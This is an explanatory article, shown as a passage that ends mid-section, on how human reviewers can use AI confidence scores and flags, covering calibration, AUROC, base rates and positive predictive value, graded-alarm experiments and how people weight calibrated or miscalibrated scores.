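# How many uncertainty signals can a human overseer actually use?

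## What does an uncertainty signal tell an overseer?

An uncertainty signal is an indication, attached to an AI system's output, of how likely that output is to be wrong. It may be a number, a colour, a hedging phrase or a warning flag. Such signals matter because people cannot check everything. An organisation that puts thousands of cases a day through a language model usually wants a person, the overseer or reviewer, to review the doubtful outputs and correct or stop them, while the rest go through unread. Many plans for scalable oversight (methods meant to keep human supervision reliable as AI outputs become too many or too hard to check unaided) assume the same division of labour.

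Suppose a civil servant's department uses a language model to sort parliamentary questions by policy topic. Her screen shows each question, the topic the model chose and a confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of how likely that topic is to be correct. Questions that score below a set threshold are flagged for her to check. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) calculated what this rule would flag among 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers, with a threshold of 0.99. In the default set-up, the model, GPT-4o, chose the same topic as human coders on 69.6% of questions. The rule flagged 36% of the outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, so the flagged outputs were more often wrong. But changes to the prompt and answer format moved the flagged share between 0.9% and 41.0%, while accuracy hardly changed. In the set-up that flagged only 0.9%, the model wrote out its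 reasoning first, and the software may have read the score from a point in the text before the final answer. The civil servant could not have seen this from her screen.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. The score that takes the least computation combines these probabilities, for instance by averaging their logarithms. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that this score describes the wording and doesn't give the probability that the answer as a whole is correct. The score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when they averaged only the tokens in the answer itself, but much less well when they included everything the model had written, including formatting. Training a model to suit its users' preferences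 may also make these probabilities less trustworthy, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

An overseer can also ask the model to give a percentage confidence with its answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works with any commercial system. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a small open model, Llama 3.2, in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. On school mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it got 65% right.

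A developer can also put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. Each extra answer costs another run, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Something like this happened in Yorke's experiment, where all eight set-ups agreed on a topic that differed from the human coders' choice for 191 questions. (Some questions fit two topics, so the coders were not necessarily right.)

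Finally, a second model can score the answer. It may be a general model prompted to grade the answer, or a small predictor trained on past answers marked right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch built such a predictor, with only 2,305 parameters, that reads the answering model's internal state.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated when it matches actual accuracy, so about 80% of the outputs scored 80% are right. The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Outputs are sorted into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between each bin's average score and the share of its outputs that are right, weighted by bin size.

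Researchers separately measure how well a signal ranks right outputs above wrong ones. They use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

A score can be well calibrated but rank outputs poorly, or the reverse. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with two outputs, one wrong and one right. If both are scored at 50%, calibration is perfect because half of them are right, but the scores don't help find the wrong one. If the wrong one is scored at 90% and the right one at 99%, the ranking is perfect but the scores are much too high. Equal scores could also occur in a real system. One that is wrong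 2% of the time could print "98% confident" on every output and be perfectly calibrated without helping an overseer find the errors. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that calibration error on its own can mislead in this way.

Both failures occur in practice. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7% over 87 conjectures, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine successes. A mathematician would be badly misled by treating the estimates as probabilities but could use them to decide what to attempt first, although nine successes are little evidence for judging a ranking.

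Alves and Vermeersch found the opposite failure. Their two-billion-parameter model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all reading comprehension, and got 81% right. Its self-reported scores had a calibration error of 0.07, among the lowest of the methods they compared, but an AUROC of only 0.57. The trained predictor had a calibration error of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. The predictor is fairly clearly more useful to a reviewer, because poor calibration is easy to repair. Rescaling its scores against graded answers cut the error to 0.006. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it could not raise the AUROC of the self-reports. A threshold on the predictor's scores could let 62% of the answers through at 95% accuracy, while no threshold on the self-reports reached 90%.

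That result comes from one small model, and larger models can do better when asked to state their confidence as a number. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve recent models on questions about satellite imagery, and the AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Stated confidence may still be a weaker signal than agreement among samples when an overseer can afford repeated runs. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable difference in calibration error between the two, but agreement did more than twice as well on a measure of how far a score separates cases of high accuracy from cases of low accuracy.

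Calibration matters most when a person reads a model's confidence score directly, and it varies a great deal between models. In *EarthRecord*, Gemini 3 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its runs and was right in 85% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 2% of its runs and was right in all of those. A reviewer who switched from one model to the other would have to relearn what 0.9 means.

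A confident error, meaning a wrong output with a high confidence score, is worse for the reviewer because it isn't flagged. Checking the flagged items more carefully won't find it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models guess who wrote a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time, and 5.1% of all its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. For Claude Fable 5.2, which tended to understate its confidence, that share was 0.3%.

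### Ten thousand outputs, two hundred of them wrong

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 200 of them are wrong. That makes the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact wrong, 2%. Suppose also that the threshold catches 80% of the wrong outputs and flags 10% of the good ones. The reviewer then receives 160 true flags and 980 false alarms, and 40 wrong outputs get through as misses. Of the 1,140 flags, 14% are real. This last figure is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the standard formula for it. If *s* is the share of wrong outputs that the threshold catches, *f* the share of good outputs that it flags, and *b* the base rate, then

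$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.14$$

A signal with a PPV of 14% is still useful. A flagged output is seven times as likely to be wrong as an average one, and the error rate among unflagged outputs falls to about 0.45%. But an overseer who checks the flagged outputs will find nothing wrong with six out of every seven.

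Many people expect a much higher figure from a threshold that catches 80% of errors. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes the same mistake in medicine, which is to confuse the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. Because a screening test detects about 86% of prostate cancers, people may wrongly conclude that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has cancer.

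The base rate is what separates the two. Monaghan and colleagues treat *s* and *f* as fairly stable features of a test, whereas the PPV moves with the population. Here is the same threshold applied to 10,000 outputs from better and worse systems:

| Base rate | Wrong outputs | True flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 995 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
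| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

A more accurate AI system can make the reviewer's job harder. If its error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, flags drop only from 1,140 to 1,007, while the flags that mark real errors drop from 160 to 8. The reviewer does nearly as much work but finds one error in every 126 checks.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations in research papers, also assuming a base rate of about 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest PPV of the independent tools, at about 16%. It achieved this by flagging only 5% of the genuine citations, but it missed more than half of the fabricated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the fabrications but flagged 16% of the genuine citations, which by the formula gives a PPV of about 10%.

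The trained predictor of Alves and Vermeersch had a much higher PPV, 43%, largely because 19% of all answers in that test were wrong. Their figures imply that the threshold caught about 85% of the errors and flagged about 27% of the correct answers. At a base rate of 2%, those rates would give a PPV of only 6%, so the running example is, if anything, a little generous to the signal.

A stricter threshold for raising flags reduces false alarms but misses more errors. To have half the flags be correct and still catch 80% of the errors, the system would have to flag only 1.6% of good outputs instead of 10%. That requires a score that ranks outputs better, which recalibration cannot provide.

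### From a flag to a correction

A flag corrects nothing by itself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. For a reviewer with a queue of flags, that comes down to five steps:

1. Notice the signal.
2. Interpret it, which means having some idea of what a score of 0.7 or a red flag implies about this output.
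3. Decide whether to check, against the pull of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking.
4. Check, with enough time and knowledge to tell a wrong output from a right one.
5. Act, by correcting or stopping the output.

Failure at any step wastes the signal. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer completes each of the five steps 90% of the time and that the steps are independent. The reviewer then completes all five 59% of the time, so the 160 true flags lead to about 94 corrections. About 66 flagged errors and the 40 missed ones remain, which is more than half of the day's 200 errors.

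The later steps are easy to neglect because they have little to do with the signal. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues also cite four things an effective overseer must have: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a tired reviewer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. A better confidence score helps the overseer recognise problems but does little to provide the other three.

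A flag can be worse than no flag if the reviewer then fails to correct the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-assistance payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. A failed correction still uses up review time. And when the simulation combines AI flags with ordinary review, only unflagged cases go on to ordinary review, so a flagged error that the reviewer fails to correct gets no second review.

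### Three different counts

"How many uncertainty signals can an overseer use?" could mean any of three things, and the limits differ.

One thing to count is the number of levels per signal, meaning how many degrees of confidence a person can tell apart and treat differently. A system that reports confidence as a percentage may use far fewer than a hundred values. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI scoring in educational assessment, one small model used 36 distinct confidence values and another used three. How many of those 36 values would change what a reviewer does depends on the reviewer.

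Another is the number of signals per output. For one parliamentary question, the civil servant's screen might show a confidence score, a highlighted phrase, a warning about a missing source and a second model's objection. She then has to combine these signals, which may conflict.

The last is the number of flags per reviewer, or how many items a person can check properly in a day. The display in the running example is about as simple as possible, with one signal per output and two levels, flagged or not. The reviewer still receives 1,140 items a day, which would take 38 hours to check at two minutes each.

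## How many levels of confidence can a person act on?

People can generally tell apart more levels of confidence than they act on. For example, a reviewer can see that 73% differs from 74%, but will almost certainly treat the two outputs alike.

### Telling levels apart

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on absolute judgement, in which a person identifies stimuli from a known set, one at a time. In one experiment, listeners heard tones that differed only in pitch and identified each by number. They never confused the tones when there were two or three and rarely did when there were four, but they made frequent mistakes when there were five or more.

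Miller measured the limit in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Across loudness, saltiness, length and other simple qualities, the average limit was 2.6 bits, or six to seven categories. The limits ranged from about three categories for the curvature of a line to about fifteen for the position of a pointer on a scale.

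This limit applies to some uncertainty displays. If a screen shades doubtful phrases more darkly, the reviewer has to judge brightness, and people can reliably distinguish only about five levels of brightness. They can probably distinguish about ten levels on an unlabelled confidence bar, judging by an experiment in which people estimated a pointer's position between two marks. Letting them answer with any number from 0 to 100 did not increase the number of positions they could distinguish. The limit does not apply to a printed percentage, because people recognise digits, like words or faces, by several features at once.

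People can't act differently on shades they confuse, so Miller's number is a ceiling for displays of that kind. But it isn't evidence that people would take seven different actions, because participants in these experiments only had to name what they saw or heard, not act on it.

A reviewer of AI outputs often has just two options, which are to check an output or let it pass. If a check costs *c* and an uncaught error costs *L*, and if a check always finds the error, then checking an output that has probability *p* of being wrong is worthwhile when

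$$p\,L > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes two minutes and an uncaught error takes an hour to repair, checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The reviewer only needs to know which side of that line the score falls on, so a hundred levels are no more useful than two. Extra levels can help a reviewer who has more than two options, has too little time to check everything above the line, or has information about the case that the model lacks.

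### Graded alarms

Alarm designers faced this problem long before language models existed. A conventional alarm has two levels, silent and sounding, and designers tend to set it to sound on slight evidence so that it doesn't miss a real emergency. Many of its alarms are therefore false, and operators respond to fewer of them (the cry-wolf effect). In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested alerts that also indicated how likely a real event was. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four displayed numbers for a "signal". The graded alerts helped them divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload.

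That left open how many grades to use. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared two, three and four levels. They divided 44 master's students into three groups and had each student do two jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant. In one job, the student subtracted three-digit numbers to order chemicals, with 15 seconds for each order. In the other, a container came past about every ten seconds with a coloured light, and the student had five seconds to decide whether to press a repair button. Thirty percent of the containers were bad, but students could not inspect them, so the light was the only evidence. Correct orders earned points, while unnecessary repairs and missed bad containers lost points in equal amounts. Before the main session, each student practised on 100 containers with feedback and then learned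 the true PPV of each light.

All three groups relied on an equally good simulated detector. Researchers measure a detector's sensitivity as *d′*, the distance between its average readings for bad and good items, counted in standard deviations. Here *d′* was 1.7. In every version the light also changed from green at the same reading, which produced 68 alerts per 100 containers. The versions differed only in how they divided up those alerts:

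| Alarm | Light | PPV | Times shown | Repairs by the average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

The total number of repairs did not differ significantly between the groups, but the students with graded lights targeted their repairs better. Those with four levels made the fewest wrong decisions and those with two levels the most. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs. The groups did not differ significantly in how many bad containers they missed or how many orders they completed.

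The fourth level seems to have helped by making the weakest warnings easy to ignore. A student following the best policy would have gained nothing from it. Both kinds of error count equally, so the best policy is to repair whenever the PPV is above 50%. With three levels, that means repairing on red and never on yellow, which gives about 17 errors among the 68 alerts. With four levels, the best policy also gives about 17, because amber has a PPV of 50% and repairing on it leads to as many errors as ignoring it. But the three-level group repaired on 12 of the 52 yellow lights, which by the table's figures brought their errors to about 22. The four-level group made about 18.

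Psychologists call the three-level group's habit probability matching, which means responding to an alert about as often as it turns out to be real. If a share *p* of the alerts are real, someone who always chooses the more likely answer is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), while a matcher is wrong with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a light with a PPV of 29%, the error rates are 29% and 41%. So a level in the middle of the scale can do harm if people respond to it half the time instead of always responding or always ignoring it.

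Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the four-level group was treating amber as red and yellow as green. These students responded to most red and amber lights and to almost no yellow ones. If so, they had reduced four levels to two, and the benefit came from a stricter threshold.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students and the same task. They compared the three earlier alarms with a stricter two-level alarm, which turned red only where the four-level alarm turned amber. By the table's figures, the stricter alarm would sound for about 34 containers in 100, of which 23 would be bad. About seven bad containers would pass under a green light, compared with about one for the looser two-level alarm. Yet the students with the stricter alarm missed the fewest bad containers of all four groups. They trusted it enough to repair routinely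 on red, so nearly all the bad containers they missed were ones the alarm had marked green. Students in the other groups ignored many alerts, some of which were real.

The suspicion about the four-level alarm was largely right. Of the 14 students who used it, ten ignored nearly all of the lower warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the higher ones, as they would to an alarm. The four-level alarm still beat the looser two-level alarm on overall accuracy, while the three-level alarm did not beat it significantly.

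In these experiments 30% of the items were bad, and nobody could look inside a container. A reviewer who can open a flagged output and check it loses much less to a false alarm than a student who has to repair a container without checking it, so these results don't show that AI systems should simply raise fewer flags. Zirk and colleagues limit their advice to situations where nothing else, such as a way to verify alarms, prevents the cry-wolf effect. They also doubt that many developers would deliberately build a detector that misses more when they could be held responsible for the misses, and they suggest four levels as a compromise.

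### Beyond four levels

Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested up to five levels with 48 participants, who had a third task to do at the same time. People with four or five levels made better decisions than people with three, but five brought no detectable gain over four. With four levels, participants responded to 97% of red lights, 97% of orange ones and 15% of yellow ones. With five, they responded to the four alert colours at about three different rates, since red and orange again did not differ significantly. They responded to the added yellow-orange light 36% of the time, significantly more often than to plain yellow.

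That experiment had only 16 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from the fifth level. But Shurtleff (1991) also found no differences among four, six and eight levels in a task of telling friends from foes, although four and eight both beat a two-level alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from graded alerts over two-level ones in warning of conflicts with other aircraft.

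People also merge levels when the levels are words. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants saw a forecast of the chance that a quantity would cross a limit, with a label giving the forecaster's confidence as low, medium or high. They then decided whether to turn a system off. Compared with high confidence, low confidence led people to turn the system off more often when the forecast risk was 25% and less often when it was 50% or 75%, which is a sensible pattern. But at forecast risks of 5% and 25%, people rarely decided differently under medium confidence than under high, so three labels may give people only two usable levels when the risk looks low.

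### Replacing a probability with a yes or no

In the chemical-plant experiments, the light was all that people had to go on. A reviewer of AI outputs usually forms an opinion of her own as well, and has to combine it with the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether people do this better with fewer levels. They trained a model on 300,000 loan applicants and their repayment records. They then asked 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years of experience on average, to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications. Each correct decision earned ten cents. Every specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions:

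| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The model's probability of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether that probability was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 67% |

Showing specialists a yes or no, with the scale cut at 50, beat showing them the full probability by 4 percentage points, or by 3 after adjusting for differences between the applications. The specialists also decided about 7% faster. Cutting the scale at 30 or 70 brought no clear gain over having no AI, so reducing the number of levels helps only if the cut is in the right place.

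It may seem odd that people decide better with less information. Anyone who has the score can work out the yes or no, so a perfect reasoner could never lose by seeing the score. But the specialists weren't perfect reasoners, and gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a specialist just averages her own estimate with the model's:

1. From the application, she puts the chance of repayment at 30%. The model puts it at 60%. The model has already used everything that she can see, so 60% is the better estimate and she should approve.
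2. She averages the two, gets 45% and refuses.
3. Now suppose she sees only that the score is above 50. If scores above 50 average 80%, she combines 30% with 80%, gets 55% and approves.
4. Had the score been 95%, she would have approved either way. Grouping the 60% case with the 95% case has corrected one decision and left the other alone.

Grouping can also cause mistakes. If her own estimate were only 10%, a score of 95% would raise it to 52.5% and she would correctly approve the applicant, whereas a plain "yes" would raise it to only 45% and she would wrongly refuse. Grouping helps overall when it corrects more decisions in borderline cases than it spoils in strong ones, which depends on the people and the cases. In this experiment it helped mainly because specialists approved creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused.

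The cut belonged at 50 because mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals were equally bad, so someone relying on the model alone would switch from refusing to approving at 50%. A cut at 70 would put an applicant with a 60% chance on the "no" side, with applicants who should be refused. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the switching point is close to the best place for a single cut even when the designer doesn't know what each person thinks of each case. This holds if moving the cut slightly doesn't much change who follows the signal, and if the people who follow it resemble the rest.

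People don't necessarily choose the display that works best for them. When the specialists could choose their own assistance, 69 chose the full probability, 45 a yes or no, and 35 no AI. Of those who had done best with one of the yes-or-no signals, about half asked for the probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated that about 45% of the specialists would do better with a cutoff at 30 or 70, and that giving each person the most suitable cutoff would raise accuracy by 2.5 points. The 2.5-point gain is a prediction from a statistical model of the specialists' past decisions.

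These results depend on the specialists having no useful information that the model lacked. Following the model every time would have been right in 82% of cases, compared with 74% for specialists using the best display, so on accuracy alone a lender would do better without the specialists. Lenders keep them partly because of legal liability. The coarser signal worked by getting the specialists to defer to a model they had no good reason to overrule.

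A reviewer who knows something the model doesn't may need more detail than whether the score is above 50%. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant has just lost his job, which the model could not have known, and this divides the odds of repayment by four. A score of 55% then falls to about 23%, and she should refuse. A score of 95% falls only to about 83%, and she should approve. If all she sees is "above 50", she can't tell which case she is in. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that three levels worked about as well as the full score, but no better, in a fact-checking experiment where people did add knowledge of their own. That added knowledge probably explains why the two experiments had different results, but this isn't proven, because they also differed in their tasks and participants.

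### What an extra level buys

Two levels are enough for a reviewer who can check everything the system flags and has no evidence other than the score. The reviewer with 1,140 flags a day is not in that position. Suppose the system divides its flags into yellow and red, and reserves red for scores so bad that only 1% of good outputs get them. If the scores of good and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, then *d′* is about 2.1 and 42% of the wrong outputs get a red flag. Each day the reviewer then sees 182 red flags, of which 84 (46%) are on wrong outputs, and 958 yellow flags, of which 76 (8%) are on wrong outputs.

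At two minutes each, the red flags take about six hours to check, and a reviewer who checks them finds 84 errors. A reviewer who spent the same six hours checking undivided flags in random order would find about 26. The third level directs the reviewer's limited time to the outputs that are most often wrong, though it doesn't improve the detector.

However, people may come to treat yellow as green, as most of the students did. The 76 errors under yellow flags would then get through, along with the 40 that the system never flagged. An organisation that adds a yellow level should probably count the yellow-flagged errors as missed unless it sets aside time for somebody to review them.

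More levels than that are useful mainly to software, which can sort the queue by exact score so the reviewer can start at the top without seeing the scores. A person benefits from seeing the exact score when she has other evidence to weigh against it, as the loan officer did, but only if she gives the score roughly the weight it deserves.

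## Do reviewers give a confidence score the right weight?

Reviewers often give a confidence score too much or too little weight. Sometimes they accept a wrong output because the system reports high confidence in it. Other times they keep their own wrong answer when the system has offered a better one.

### Combining the score with one's own judgement

Take the civil servant who reviews the topics a model assigns to parliamentary questions. Suppose the model gives 200 questions a confidence score of 80% and another 200 a score of 95%, and both scores are calibrated. She reads every question. From past checks, she knows she disagrees with the model on 60% of the questions it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. For simplicity, assume that whenever she disagrees with a wrong topic, her own is correct.

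| Score | Model right | Model wrong | She disagrees with a right topic | She disagrees with a wrong topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 95% | 190 | 10 | 19 | 6 |

When she disagrees with a topic scored 80%, the model is wrong in 24 cases out of 40, so she should change the topic. When she disagrees with one scored 95%, the model is wrong in only 6 cases out of 25, so she should leave it alone. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

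$$\text{odds that the output is wrong} = \frac{1-\text{score}}{\text{score}} \times \frac{P(\text{she disagrees} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{she disagrees} \mid \text{right})}$$

The second fraction is 0.6/0.1 = 6. At a score of 80%, the odds that the model is wrong are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a 60% chance. At 95%, they are about 0.32, or a 24% chance.

If she follows this rule, 42 of the 400 topics end up wrong. With complete automation bias, she would change nothing and leave 50 wrong. With complete under-reliance, she would ignore the score, trust her own reading and change all 65 topics she disagrees with. That would leave 55 wrong, five more than with no reviewer.

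The same arithmetic applies to flags. In the running example, 160 of the 1,140 flagged outputs are wrong. A reviewer who skimmed them with this level of skill would object to 96 wrong outputs and 98 good ones. About half of her objections would be right, so she needs to look more closely before she changes anything.

The rule assumes that the score and her reading are independent evidence, meaning that she is equally likely to disagree with a correct output whatever its score, and likewise with a wrong one. This assumption often fails in practice because she and the model read the same text, and the same ambiguous word can mislead both.

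### Scores that are too high or too low

Researchers usually measure how much weight people give to AI advice by asking for a person's own answer, showing them the AI's answer and then letting them revise. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, did this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. A simulated AI gave advice with high, medium or low confidence and was right on half the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of them alone.

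The researchers called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice, and miscalibrated otherwise. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones. Overconfident labels made participants more likely to follow wrong advice. The odds ratio comparing following it with rejecting it was 0.46 when the label showed high confidence and 0.14 when it showed low confidence. Underconfident labels made them more likely to reject right advice. The odds ratio comparing rejecting it with following it was 6.29 when the label showed low confidence and 0.54 when it showed high confidence.

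Fregosi and colleagues sorted the confidence labels by whether each one pointed the right way, so the 20-point gain doesn't measure the benefit of a system calibrated in the usual sense, which is sometimes right at low confidence. Anyone who obeyed the labels would do well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second. Some of the gap may also come from difficulty, because the two sets contained different puzzles. The experiment does show how readily people obey the labels. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels pointed the right way, which is about as good as chance, and participants followed them anyway. Google DeepMind likewise found that displaying a model's confidence and labels raised over-reliance.

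Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People adopted its advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time respectively. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

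Most participants with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence scores were about right. After ten practice photos without feedback, they had to say whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one answered correctly, less than the third expected from random guessing.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people, telling them how their AI was miscalibrated and giving feedback on each practice photo. About three quarters now described the AI correctly. With the overconfident AI, people followed wrong advice less often (32% of the time, down from 41%), but they also rejected more good advice, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly better than before. It would have been sensible to just subtract ten points from each confidence score, but participants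 also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

### Learning to correct a biased score

People do better with more practice and constant feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was more numerous on a screen. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so participants had only the AI's confidence score to go on. After each judgement they learned whether the AI had been right. Each person saw one of four kinds of score:

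| Kind of score | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher meant less accurate) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled how a person translates the stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

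Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Participants started at about *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.7, so they read a score of 50% as 65% and a score of 10% as 29%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. By the end, people with the overconfident AI had *b* = −1.9 and *w* of nearly 3, so they read a score of 60% as roughly 33%.

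Among people shown the reversed score, 44% were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. They mostly came to ignore the score instead of learning to read it backwards.

This is encouraging for anyone whose AI is merely too confident or not confident enough, but the task was unusually easy to learn. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and an ideal participant would have been 97% accurate. The scores' AUROC must have been above 0.99, far higher than any model's in *EarthRecord*. Participants also had no judgement of their own to combine with the score.

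A reviewer seldom gets complete feedback, because she can find out whether a flagged output was wrong by checking it, but unflagged outputs go through unread. In the model fitted to the overconfident group, general trust changed most after the AI was wrong. A reviewer rarely sees the AI's confident errors, so she may never learn that the scores are too high unless somebody also checks a sample of the unflagged outputs.

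### When a calibrated score contradicts the reviewer

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to use. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person becomes more willing to accept an output as either the AI's confidence or her own rises. They prove that, for some tasks, no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions with a calibrated score.

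An invented example shows how this can happen. A reviewer reads 400 outputs, finds each one either convincing or doubtful, and then sees a score of 60% or 80%:

| | Score 60% | Score 80% |
|---|---|---|
| She finds it doubtful | 55 of 100 right | 16 of 40 right |
| She finds it convincing | 65 of 100 right | 144 of 160 right |

The score is calibrated, since 120 of the 200 outputs scored 60% are right, as are 160 of the 200 scored 80%. The reviewer's own impressions are informative too, because the outputs that convince her are right more often than those she doubts. But among the outputs she doubts, only 40% of those scored 80% are right, compared with 55% of those scored 60%. Perhaps she doubts the higher-scored ones because of a recent rule change that the score doesn't reflect.

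If wrongly accepting an output is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, she should accept everything except doubtful outputs scored 80%, and she would decide correctly 288 times. That means accepting a doubtful output scored 60% but rejecting one scored 80%, which hardly anyone would think of doing. If she trusts higher scores more, the best she can do is accept everything, which gives 280 correct decisions.

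Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if an output is never less likely to be right when both the score and the reviewer's confidence are at least as high. They measure misalignment by the largest reversal of this pattern, which is 15 points in the example. They also prove that as misalignment falls, the loss from trusting higher scores more falls in proportion. One remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence. In the example, the screen would show 55% or 40% for doubtful outputs and 65% or 90% for convincing ones. The reviewer would have to record her confidence before seeing the score, which takes time.

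*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with a card game. The game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and players bet on its colour. They first saw 21 cards from the pile and made a guess, then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. They played 24 rounds and earned £0.12 for each point they finished with. About 100 people played in each of four groups, and another 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI's confidence score.

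The AI was calibrated by design. Whenever it gave a given probability, half of the piles were somewhat redder than that and half somewhat less red. In the misaligned group, the game tended to show too few red cards from the redder piles and too many from the others, which gave players the wrong impression of which piles were redder. The largest reversal was 20 points in this group, 10 points in a group whose cards exaggerated the difference between the piles, and 6 points in a group that saw an unbiased sample.

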